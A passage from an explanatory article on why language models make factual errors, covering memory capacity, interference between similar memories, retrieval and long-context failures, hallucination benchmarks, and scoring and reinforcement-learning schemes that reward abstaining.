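(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

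The second part is plain guessing. In the first, δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate on seen facts with r bits for each. It comes from solving this equation for D, the share of stored answers that come out wrong:

r = log₂K − h₂(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

Here h₂ is h with logarithms to base 2. With ten possible answers, storing each fact perfectly takes log₂10, or about 3.32 bits. Wang and colleagues calculated the limits for a model with 160 bits and 5,000 possible questions.

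| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error on seen facts | Minimum error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the model sees more facts, it recalls each of them less reliably but gets more questions right overall. At best, a model that stores 2,000 facts unreliably gets about 725 of the 5,000 questions right, while one that stores 48 facts perfectly and guesses the rest gets about 543 right. A test that counts only right answers therefore gives the higher score to the model with the unreliable memory.

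If a model can abstain and a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, storing 48 facts perfectly becomes the better choice. The model could answer those 48 questions and decline the other 4,952, never stating anything false. But Wang and colleagues' calculation assumes that the model can identify the questions it has seen without using any memory. In practice, a model may need more memory to record which facts it has stored than to store the facts themselves. If the 48 were a random selection, recording which ones they were would take about 386 bits, more than twice the 160 bits needed for the answers.

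To test the theory, Wang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B invented names, each with a random digit from 0 to 9. They varied the number of facts and the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many weights the adapter adds. The table shows the error rate on names the model had seen, where random guessing would give 90%.

| Facts | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
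| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

More facts led to more errors, and larger adapters reduced them, as the theory predicts. But the adapters probably hadn't run out of capacity. The digits for 8,192 names contain only about 27,000 bits. Even the rank-4 adapter had about 3 million trainable weights, going by Qwen3-8B's published dimensions. It could have stored roughly 500,000 bits at the 0.17 bits per weight that Guo and Li measured in their own rank-4 adapters.

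Many of these errors are more likely due to too little training than to a lack of space. Training presented each fact only 20 times, in two wordings over ten passes. A larger adapter may have learned more from those 20 presentations, rather than just having more room for facts.

Some errors also came from recall rather than storage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model that had learned 2,048 such facts, was wrong 5.2% of the time when the question used a familiar form and 19.6% when the researchers paraphrased it. The model must have stored many of the facts it got wrong in the paraphrased questions.

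### Rules and facts in the same memory

Real knowledge includes both arbitrary facts and patterns. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, a model that has learned the rule for grandmothers doesn't have to store Carol's relation to Alice. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, models got 44.7% of 8,192 questions wrong when every answer was independent, but 9.1% when the answers followed from about 820 underlying facts.

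The rules themselves also take up memory. Xu and colleagues divide what a model retains from its training text into three parts:

total = rules + facts that the rules don't explain + traces of which examples it happened to see

If a model's total memory is fixed, the bits it uses for the rules or the traces are unavailable for arbitrary facts. Suppose a model has 10,000 bits for 1,000 arbitrary facts and the rules that link them. If it uses 3,000 bits for the rules, 7 bits remain for each fact. A model that accepts every true fact must then accept at least 0.8% of false claims, instead of 0.1% with 10 bits per fact. A model can therefore reason well with general rules and still misstate facts about individuals.

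Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on triples of this kind and varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. Models of the same size accepted more false triples when there were more rules, and larger models accepted fewer. The test counted every false triple that scored at least as high as the worst-learned true one, so a single badly learned fact could raise the count sharply. The experiments didn't measure how much memory the rules took, so they support the direction of the theory's predictions but not the specific numbers.

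### Interference between similar memories

These calculations treat every false claim as equally easy to mistake for a fact. But people confuse a memory most easily with something related to it. Psychologists demonstrate this with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott test, in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". About 55% of the time, they later remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list.

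Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, gave the 24 published lists to an *embedding model*, which converts text into vectors so that related meanings have similar vectors. They counted a word as remembered if its similarity to the list exceeded a threshold, which they set so that no unrelated word passed. The related but absent word passed for 14 of the 24 lists (58.3%).

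The close match to the human figure depends on how the researchers chose the threshold. They didn't tune it to match people, but a different rule would have given a different rate. The result still shows that a system can produce this kind of false memory simply because it represents related words in similar ways.

Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, argue that the problem affects a broad class of memories. Their proofs use five conditions:

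- The memory represents items as vectors and retrieves those with a high enough similarity score.
- Only an item's meaning determines whether it is relevant.
- The vectors are the best possible for a limited storage budget.
- Other items can fall arbitrarily close to any stored item, in a space with a limited number of dimensions.
- A falsely recalled item lies close to a weighted average of the true ones.

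If similar items keep arriving without limit, some land near an old item, and the chance of retrieving the old one falls towards zero. False recall is simpler to explain. Suppose three true items score 0.84, 0.88 and 0.92, and the vector of a false item is exactly their average. The false item then scores 0.88, so any threshold low enough to accept all three true items also accepts it. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the false item, but also two of the true ones. A stricter threshold may therefore be justified when false recall is more harmful, though the memory then loses true items too.

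The researchers report that all 24 absent words in the test meet the condition about averages, but the embedding model rejected ten of them. The theorem therefore implies that, on each of those ten lists, the model failed to accept at least one studied word by a sufficient margin. So the theorem doesn't fully describe the test it is meant to explain.

Ray Barman and colleagues then compared five kinds of memory.

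| Memory | False recall on the word lists | Effect of similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Database of vectors | 58.3% | Gradual forgetting |
| Graph that links similar items | 20.8% | Gradual forgetting |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts in its context | 0% | Near-perfect below 100 similar items, near zero above 200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts in its weights | 0% | Lower accuracy where similar text is common |
| Keyword search over files | 0% | None |

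Only keyword search was free of interference, and it agreed with a search by meaning on just 15.5% of queries. The researchers conclude that systems escape interference only by giving up generalisation. But the low agreement isn't necessarily a failure, because keyword search may be better at finding an exact name.

The theorem leaves another way to avoid these errors, because it doesn't cover a memory that has an exact record or an outside check. Because Qwen2.5-7B could read the word list in its prompt, it rejected every word that wasn't on it. A system can therefore search by meaning and check the results against a record without giving up generalisation. The researchers, who declare a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs, regard such checks as workarounds with drawbacks.

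### From embeddings to facts in the weights

An embedding database stores each item separately and compares it with the query. A language model doesn't store facts in its weights as a list of separate items, so results from embeddings may not apply to them. The zero for Qwen2.5-7B's weights in the word-list test isn't evidence either way, because the words were in the model's context.

The direct evidence about weights comes from PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about entities of varying popularity. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered all the questions that resembled fewer than 50 Wikipedia passages, but only 11.3% of those that resembled more than 1,000. Ray Barman and colleagues interpret the drop as interference between stored facts.

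Other explanations are possible. Questions with many neighbours may be of a harder type, such as those about songs with common titles. A separate embedding model measured the similarity, so the number of neighbours doesn't show how close the facts are inside Qwen2.5-7B, nor does it separate passages that support the right answer from those that compete with it. A more convincing test would vary the similarity of the facts and keep everything else the same. The overshadowing experiments come closer, because the researchers chose which facts competed and how often each appeared.

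Research on recall inside language models also suggests that they do more than search by similarity. Such a search can't tell whether Becquerel, Lippmann or Pierre Curie supervised Marie Curie's doctorate, because all three are closely associated with her. In the models that Geva and colleagues studied, attention heads selected different attributes of the same subject depending on the relation. A model can therefore distinguish closely associated people if it uses the relation properly, and interference would matter mainly when that selection is weak.

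Stored facts may still interfere with one another. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) describes an account based on *superposition*, in which a network represents more things than its vectors have dimensions, so the representations must overlap. If the vectors point in nearly random directions in a space of N dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of dimensions would halve it. In this account, interference never disappears, but it should be weaker in larger models, and a fact that appears often in training has a stronger signal that can exceed the interference.

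### Whether large models run out of room

Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found that models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. Guo and Li's small networks came close to that figure, but their adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable weight. An adapter makes small adjustments to a finished model, so the higher figure is probably a better guide to pre-training.

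As a rough calculation, suppose a knowledge base contains 10 billion true triples, which link 100 million entities through 10,000 relations. There are 10²⁰ possible triples, or 10 billion for each true one, so an exact list takes about 35 bits per fact, or 350 billion bits in total. The entities' names would add about 10 billion bits, at 100 bits each. At two bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold 2 trillion bits, and the knowledge base would fill about a sixth of that. At 0.17 bits per weight, the same model could hold only 170 billion bits, which is too few for the knowledge base.

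Even at the higher figure, much of that memory isn't available for names and dates, because the same weights must also support grammar, reasoning, programming and many languages. Guo and Li argue that training gives these priority because they improve the model's predictions far more often than a rare fact does. Common training methods also discourage a network from memorising individual examples. The number of rare facts a model can store is therefore limited by the memory that training allocates to them, which may be much smaller than the total.

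Earlier experiments suggest that models make errors long before they reach their memory capacity. At two bits per weight, Hron and colleagues' largest model had roughly 500 bits for each triple in their smallest dataset, many times what an exact list would need. It still misstated some of the facts it had seen, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of those errors.

Smith and colleagues provide the broadest evidence from finished models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. Software called SourceVerify checked whether each reference was real and its details correct, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. In a separate check, people agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4% of ratings, and it never accepted a reference that they judged fake. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify,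 but his ratings didn't count in that check.

They combined accuracy and relevance into a quality score between 0 and 1, and fitted a formula to the results of 16 open models with 1 to 405 billion weights:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality. According to its coefficients, making a model 10 times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

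Larger models also recalled less well-known papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B referenced correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. This agrees with the general finding that larger open models answer more factual questions correctly.

Large models still do worse on rare topics than on common ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, but 0.43 on rural school dropout, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the sizes of the models used to derive it.

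DeepSeek V4 Pro probably had room for the rarer papers. If there are 300 million scholarly works and a reference to each takes 500 bits, all the references would take 150 billion bits, less than 5% of what 1.6 trillion weights could hold at two bits each. A paper on a rare topic probably appeared only a few times in the training text, which may be too few for the model to learn it. If larger models learn more from each appearance, they would recall more of the rare papers even when smaller models have space left.

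The test also encouraged false answers. The prompt told each model to provide ten references and no commentary, so a model that knew only four had to guess the other six to follow the instructions. The scores therefore measure recall under pressure to answer. A model allowed to return a shorter list might recall no more papers but invent far fewer.

These results don't show whether the models lacked room for rare facts or saw them too few times, because Smith and colleagues couldn't change what the models were trained on. Researchers could test this by training models of the same size on the same text while repeating some rare facts more often. If a model learned the repeated facts without losing others, it had room for them. If it lost other facts, it was already close to full, and only more weights or a store of facts outside the model would help.

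## What search and long contexts fix and what they leave

A search tool gives a model access to facts outside its weights, so it can correctly answer questions about facts it never learned. Search helps less when the model has the right text but still links the names in it incorrectly.

### From a question to an answer with sources

Systems that fetch text before they answer use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which usually has four steps:

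1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine ranks pages or database entries by how well they match each query.
3. The software copies the best matches, or passages from them, into the model's context.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, using both the retrieved text and its weights.

The weights still affect every token, so what the model learned in training can influence the answer even when the page says something different. If a user asks who supervised Curie's doctorate, a system with search could go wrong in at least four ways.

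| What goes wrong | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns a bad page | The page is the encyclopedia article that wrongly names Becquerel | Finding |
| The model misreads a good page | The page names Lippmann as supervisor and Becquerel as a fellow prize-winner, and the model swaps them | Linking |
| The model merges two pages | One page is about Curie and one about her daughter Irène, and the model names Irène's supervisor | Linking |
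| Parametric memory overrides the page | The page names only Lippmann, and the model answers "Becquerel" | Linking |

A better search engine would prevent failures to find the right text, including those in which a search by meaning confuses similar items. It would not prevent failures to link entities correctly when the right text is already in the context.

For short questions, the main difficulty is finding the right page. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores from Google's FACTS benchmark, which has separate closed-book and search tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% closed-book and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so these differences only roughly measure the benefit of search. Still, the gap between the two models fell from about 46 points closed-book to 11 with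 search.

### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers, in which a model has to explain something. It used 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second model read the conversation and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. Every question included an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

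Fan and colleagues checked the answers with an automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini. For law, research and medicine, they used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer. The judge searched for each cited source, read its full text where necessary, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the citation was incorrect or the source didn't support the claim. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it used a package, function or installation command that doesn't exist.

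A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, or if it is true but the model cites the wrong source. The failure rates therefore don't measure how many statements are false, and they aren't comparable with closed-book rates from AA-Omniscience. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of citations and 87.9% of content judgements. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgements.

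The table shows hallucination rates, in per cent, without and with web search. GPT-5.2 ran in its reasoning mode.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. Search made Claude slightly worse at programming and did not help GPT-5.2 with legal cases.

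### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. The last row below is calculated by subtracting the share of bad citations from the overall hallucination rate.

| Share of claims (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation wrong or source nonexistent | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
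| Claim not supported by the cited source | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Citation correct but claim unsupported | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

The rows overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Search removed most of the bad citations for both models. But the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real but unsupportive source hardly changed, partly because the model cited many more real sources with search. Among its claims with a correct citation, the unsupported share fell from about 66% to 49%.

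An unsupported claim of this kind is often a relation error. The source exists, but the link in (source, states, claim) is false, as when a court decision is cited for a point it doesn't make. In one example, a model cited the correct paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for testing models, but wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

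Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn titles more easily than contents, because many web pages repeat a paper's title while its details appear only in the full text. Search results supply the title, but often not the details. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from the links they retrieved, although the judge could. Some unsupported claims may therefore occur because the system found the right paper but couldn't get its text into the context.

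This could also explain part of the difference between the two companies' models. Claude cited encyclopedias and similar pages more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Claude's lower rate may come from citing sources that are easier to open and read, rather than from using sources more carefully.

### Model size, reasoning and earlier mistakes

Larger models hallucinated less in HalluHard. Without search, the average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. In Anthropic's 4.5 series, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest model, to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The newer GPT-5.2 had a rate of 58.8% without reasoning, 13 points below GPT-5.

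Reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's average error rate to 53.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model (76.8%) did no better than its ordinary one (75.8%). More reasoning didn't steadily reduce errors either. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources at higher settings, and a longer answer with the same error rate contains more errors.

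In the three subjects with citations, error rates rose as conversations went on. A mistake in the first turn stays in the context, so the model can copy it in the second. On research questions, models repeated between 4% and 20% of their bad first-turn citations in later turns. But Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256, so repetition can't explain much of its increase. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details. In programming, where follow-ups tended to narrow to a task such as fixing one function, error rates fell in later turns.

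In a separate closed-book test of 350 short questions, models declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about real but obscure ones. This fits the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a slightly familiar name suppresses a refusal. The result also matters for systems in which the model decides when to search, because a model that doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge may not search.

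HalluHard covers models released up to December 2025. *HalluWorld* (2026) offers a rough comparison for later models on a different task, in which researchers check statements against a fully specified artificial world. On its 12 hardest combinations of level and text format, the hallucination rate was 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 15.5% for the much older o3. The researchers chose these combinations because several models did badly on them, so the rates are higher than is typical for these models. The results still show that a newer model isn't always better at describing a world it has been told about.

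### When the context already contains the answer

Researchers can study linking alone by skipping the search and giving the model the right information. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, using databases written out as text. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat 5,000 questions about films and supplied about 20 triples with each, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The triples always included what the researchers call the core cues, those that connected the question to the answer.

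They then took two measurements inside the model. *Structural shortcut reliance* is the share of attention that goes to the core cues minus the share that goes to everything else, averaged over the answer's tokens and all attention heads. The median was 0.727, which means that about 86% of the attention went to the core cues. The *semantic alignment score* compares the model's internal vector for each answer token, h, with the vectors for the supplied triples near the answer, g₁, g₂ and so on:

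alignment = average over answer tokens of the highest cos(h, gᵢ)

A high score means the model's internal state closely resembles at least one supplied triple. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for each combination of the two measurements. It also covers questions that require two connected facts and questions about tables.

| Attention to core cues | Alignment with the triples | One fact | Two facts | Tables |
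|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| High | High | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| High | Low | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |

Models made the fewest errors when they spread their attention more widely and stayed close to the supplied facts. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that errors arise when attention fixes on a structural shortcut, or when the model drifts from the text and reverts to parametric memory. They regard drift as the more consistent sign of error.

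The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. Across the one-fact questions, attention and alignment correlated only weakly with whether an answer was right (0.05 and 0.15, ignoring the sign). Strong attention to the core cues isn't obviously a mistake, since those triples contain the answer. When alignment was low on one-fact questions, models that concentrated on the core cues made about half as many errors as those that didn't. A low alignment score shows that the model's state differs from the text, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The researchers acknowledge that they observed these patterns without intervening in the model, and that they tested no model larger than about 7 billion weights.

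They also combined the two measurements into an error detector. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it rated the wrong one as more suspicious about 83% of the time for Llama 2 and 85% for Qwen2.5-7B. But in the main experiments, they used the correct answer to identify the core cues, and a deployed system wouldn't have that answer.

### When the source is wrong and the model is right

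A more direct test for parametric memory is to give a model text that contradicts what it has learned. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia passages and asked models to summarise them. If a passage wrongly described Confucius as a US philosopher and the summary called him Chinese, the model had restored a fact that the passage no longer stated.

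Unlike in the film questions, where departing from the supplied text made the answer false, the departure here makes the answer true but unfaithful to the source. A silent correction hides mistakes that matter to a teacher who wants a summary of a student's essay or a lawyer who needs to know what a witness wrote.

The researchers altered names in two ways. One was to add random noise to a name's vector and choose the word with the closest vector, and the other was to ask GPT-4o for a plausible substitute of the same type. The table shows how often summaries restored the original name and left out the altered one. Most summaries mentioned only a few of the altered names, so the last two columns count only names that appeared in either form. Those columns were calculated from the published figures.

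| Model | Restored, all names (similar word) | Restored, names mentioned (similar word) | Restored, names mentioned (GPT-4o's substitute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 10% |

Larger models restored more names, presumably because they knew more of the original facts. The effect was much weaker with GPT-4o's substitutes. The vector-based method replaces even a long name with a single word, so some of its results probably looked odd enough to prompt a correction.

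When GPT-4o summarised a passage, it restored 11.8% of the names altered in the first quarter but only 1.0% of those altered in the last quarter. Much of this difference arises because summaries seldom mention late details. Among the names that the summary mentioned, GPT-4o restored about 41% of the early ones and 21% of the late ones. When it rephrased the whole passage instead, it restored 18.0% of the early names and 13.7% of the late ones.

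Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved their restorations. That instruction is right for summarising a faulty document, but in a search system it would make the model repeat a bad page's errors. The model would do better to report the page's claim and say that it conflicts with other evidence, but a test that only checks whether the names match can't fully distinguish such an answer from confusion.

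Some summaries contained both the original and the altered name. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes presented one name as a correction of the other, sometimes confused the two, and sometimes merged separate people into one event. In their example of merging, Leonardo DiCaprio stars in a film and Brad Pitt wins an award that year in the original text, but the summary puts both men in an award-winning film. A system could merge facts from two retrieved pages in the same way, although this example doesn't show how often that happens.

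### More text around the same facts

Long contexts can hold hundreds of pages, so developers could avoid some search failures by including more documents. But extra text can make the model worse at using the facts it has. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the relevant facts the same and varied only the amount of other text, placing the facts at the beginning, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between.

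In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question exactly. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited them without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as often as with short inputs. Yet its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then blocked all attention to the padding, so that only the distance between the facts and the question differed from the short version. The task closest to recalling a link between entities gave the values of 50 named variables and asked for the sum of three. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy on this task fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 66% to 32%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers put the facts directly before the question and the blank spaces before both,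 so the distance between facts and question isn't the only cause.

Commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every variable problem. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The published figures for Claude are unreliable, because its results on two of the four tasks are identical at every length.

These experiments measure wrong answers of every kind, not just false links. In the paper's example, the model repeats all the necessary values and then wrongly says that it can't determine the answer. Reciting the text correctly in one run also doesn't prove that the model used that text when it solved the problem in another.

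Tests suggest that some newer models are good at reporting when information is missing from a long context. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked 204 questions about figures that don't appear in a long document, and scored models on whether they avoided inventing evidence. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. The site that published the test produces industry comparisons rather than peer-reviewed research, and the test doesn't measure whether models correctly connect facts that do appear in the document.

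As a simple remedy, Du and colleagues also had the model copy out the relevant facts, then gave it only those facts and the question in a new prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a harder set of questions about documents, it raised GPT-4o's score from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. The method works only if the model copies the right passage. If it copies the paragraph about Becquerel's prize but leaves out the sentence about Lippmann, the new prompt won't contain the answer.

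## Training and scoring models to say they do not know

Some false links remain even with search and long contexts, so a system also needs a way to withhold answers that are probably wrong. Many models have an imperfect internal signal of which questions they can answer, but whether they use it depends partly on what their developers reward.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers compare models mainly by accuracy, which rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model with no information about a person's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date. A model choosing between five equally likely doctoral supervisors gains a fifth of a point on average, although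 it gives a false name four times out of five.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, then

expected score of a guess = p − L × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%. The model should abstain if its answer is 60% likely to be right, because the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and should answer if it is 80% likely to be right, because the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for an error would set the same threshold.

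The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast a wrong expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong load limit for a lift. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses the same penalty of 1 for a wrong answer to any question, so it rewards any guess that is more than 50% likely to be right.

Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an abstention would probably get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors would get 5 or 6.

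Kalai and colleagues also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many false answers.

### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose stating the scoring in the question itself, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this on the same SimpleQA questions by having a model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

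The first two columns of figures below come from questions that didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. Each cell gives the result without the check, then with it.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
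| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For every model, the check prevented more wrong answers than right ones. But it lowered accuracy, so a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

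Unlike the other gains, the gain at a penalty of zero came from giving the model a second attempt. Abstaining is pointless at that setting, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still weren't cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

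The experiment shows that scoring models on accuracy can penalize a useful safeguard. It doesn't show that benchmarks are the main reason current models still guess. Showing that would require evidence about how companies choose what to release. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that this can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge each question separately. A system that answers only a fixed set of questions shows that hallucinations are avoidable in principle, but in practice it is difficult to make a general-purpose model abstain on the right questions.

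### Training with "I don't know"

The simplest method is to find questions that a model gets wrong and fine-tune it to answer them with "I don't know". In Gekhman and colleagues' test, this removed far more wrong answers than right ones.

Reinforcement learning lets the model try both answering and abstaining. The model produces several responses to each training question, and the software scores them, for example with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a negative number for an error. Training then makes the responses that scored above the average for that question more likely. Because this method compares each response only with others to the same question, it can fail in two opposite ways.

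If no response in the group abstains, the model can't learn to abstain from that question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the required confidence. Suppose one of four answers is right. At τ = 0.65 the rewards are 0.35 and −0.65, averaging −0.40. At τ = 0.85 they are 0.15 and −0.85, averaging −0.60. In both cases, the right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, because subtracting the average cancels the heavier penalty.

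The opposite failure occurs when a group contains only errors and abstentions. If six responses are wrong and score −1, and two abstain and score 0, the average is −0.75, so training pushes the model towards abstaining, even if it would have found the right answer on a ninth attempt. *KARL* (2026) reports that most of what the model learns about abstention early in training comes from such groups, and calls the result an "abstention trap".

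*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model abstained on 41.0% of the questions. The same reward made the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce false answers, because the original model produced "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

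A larger penalty doesn't necessarily make a model more selective either. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most problems where abstaining would have scored better on average. Slightly above that penalty, it was selective, but it abstained on only 11% of the problems it had often failed before training, compared with 1% of the others.

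At four times the critical penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had always solved. Answering at that level was worthwhile only if the answer was at least 90% likely to be right, but in two runs only 77% and 80% of the model's answers were right. These problems required reasoning rather than recall, so the same penalties might affect factual questions differently.

Some newer methods adjust the reward to each question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, the basic reward for abstaining is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 80%, the average reward is 0.8 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining, and at 20% the values are reversed. *REIN* (2026) samples several answers to the same question and doesn't treat one failure as a reason to abstain if another sample was correct. Both methods need training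 questions with known answers, so they can only estimate what a model knows beyond those questions.

### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of its answers users see. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026 by testing Qwen3-14B on short questions, without search.

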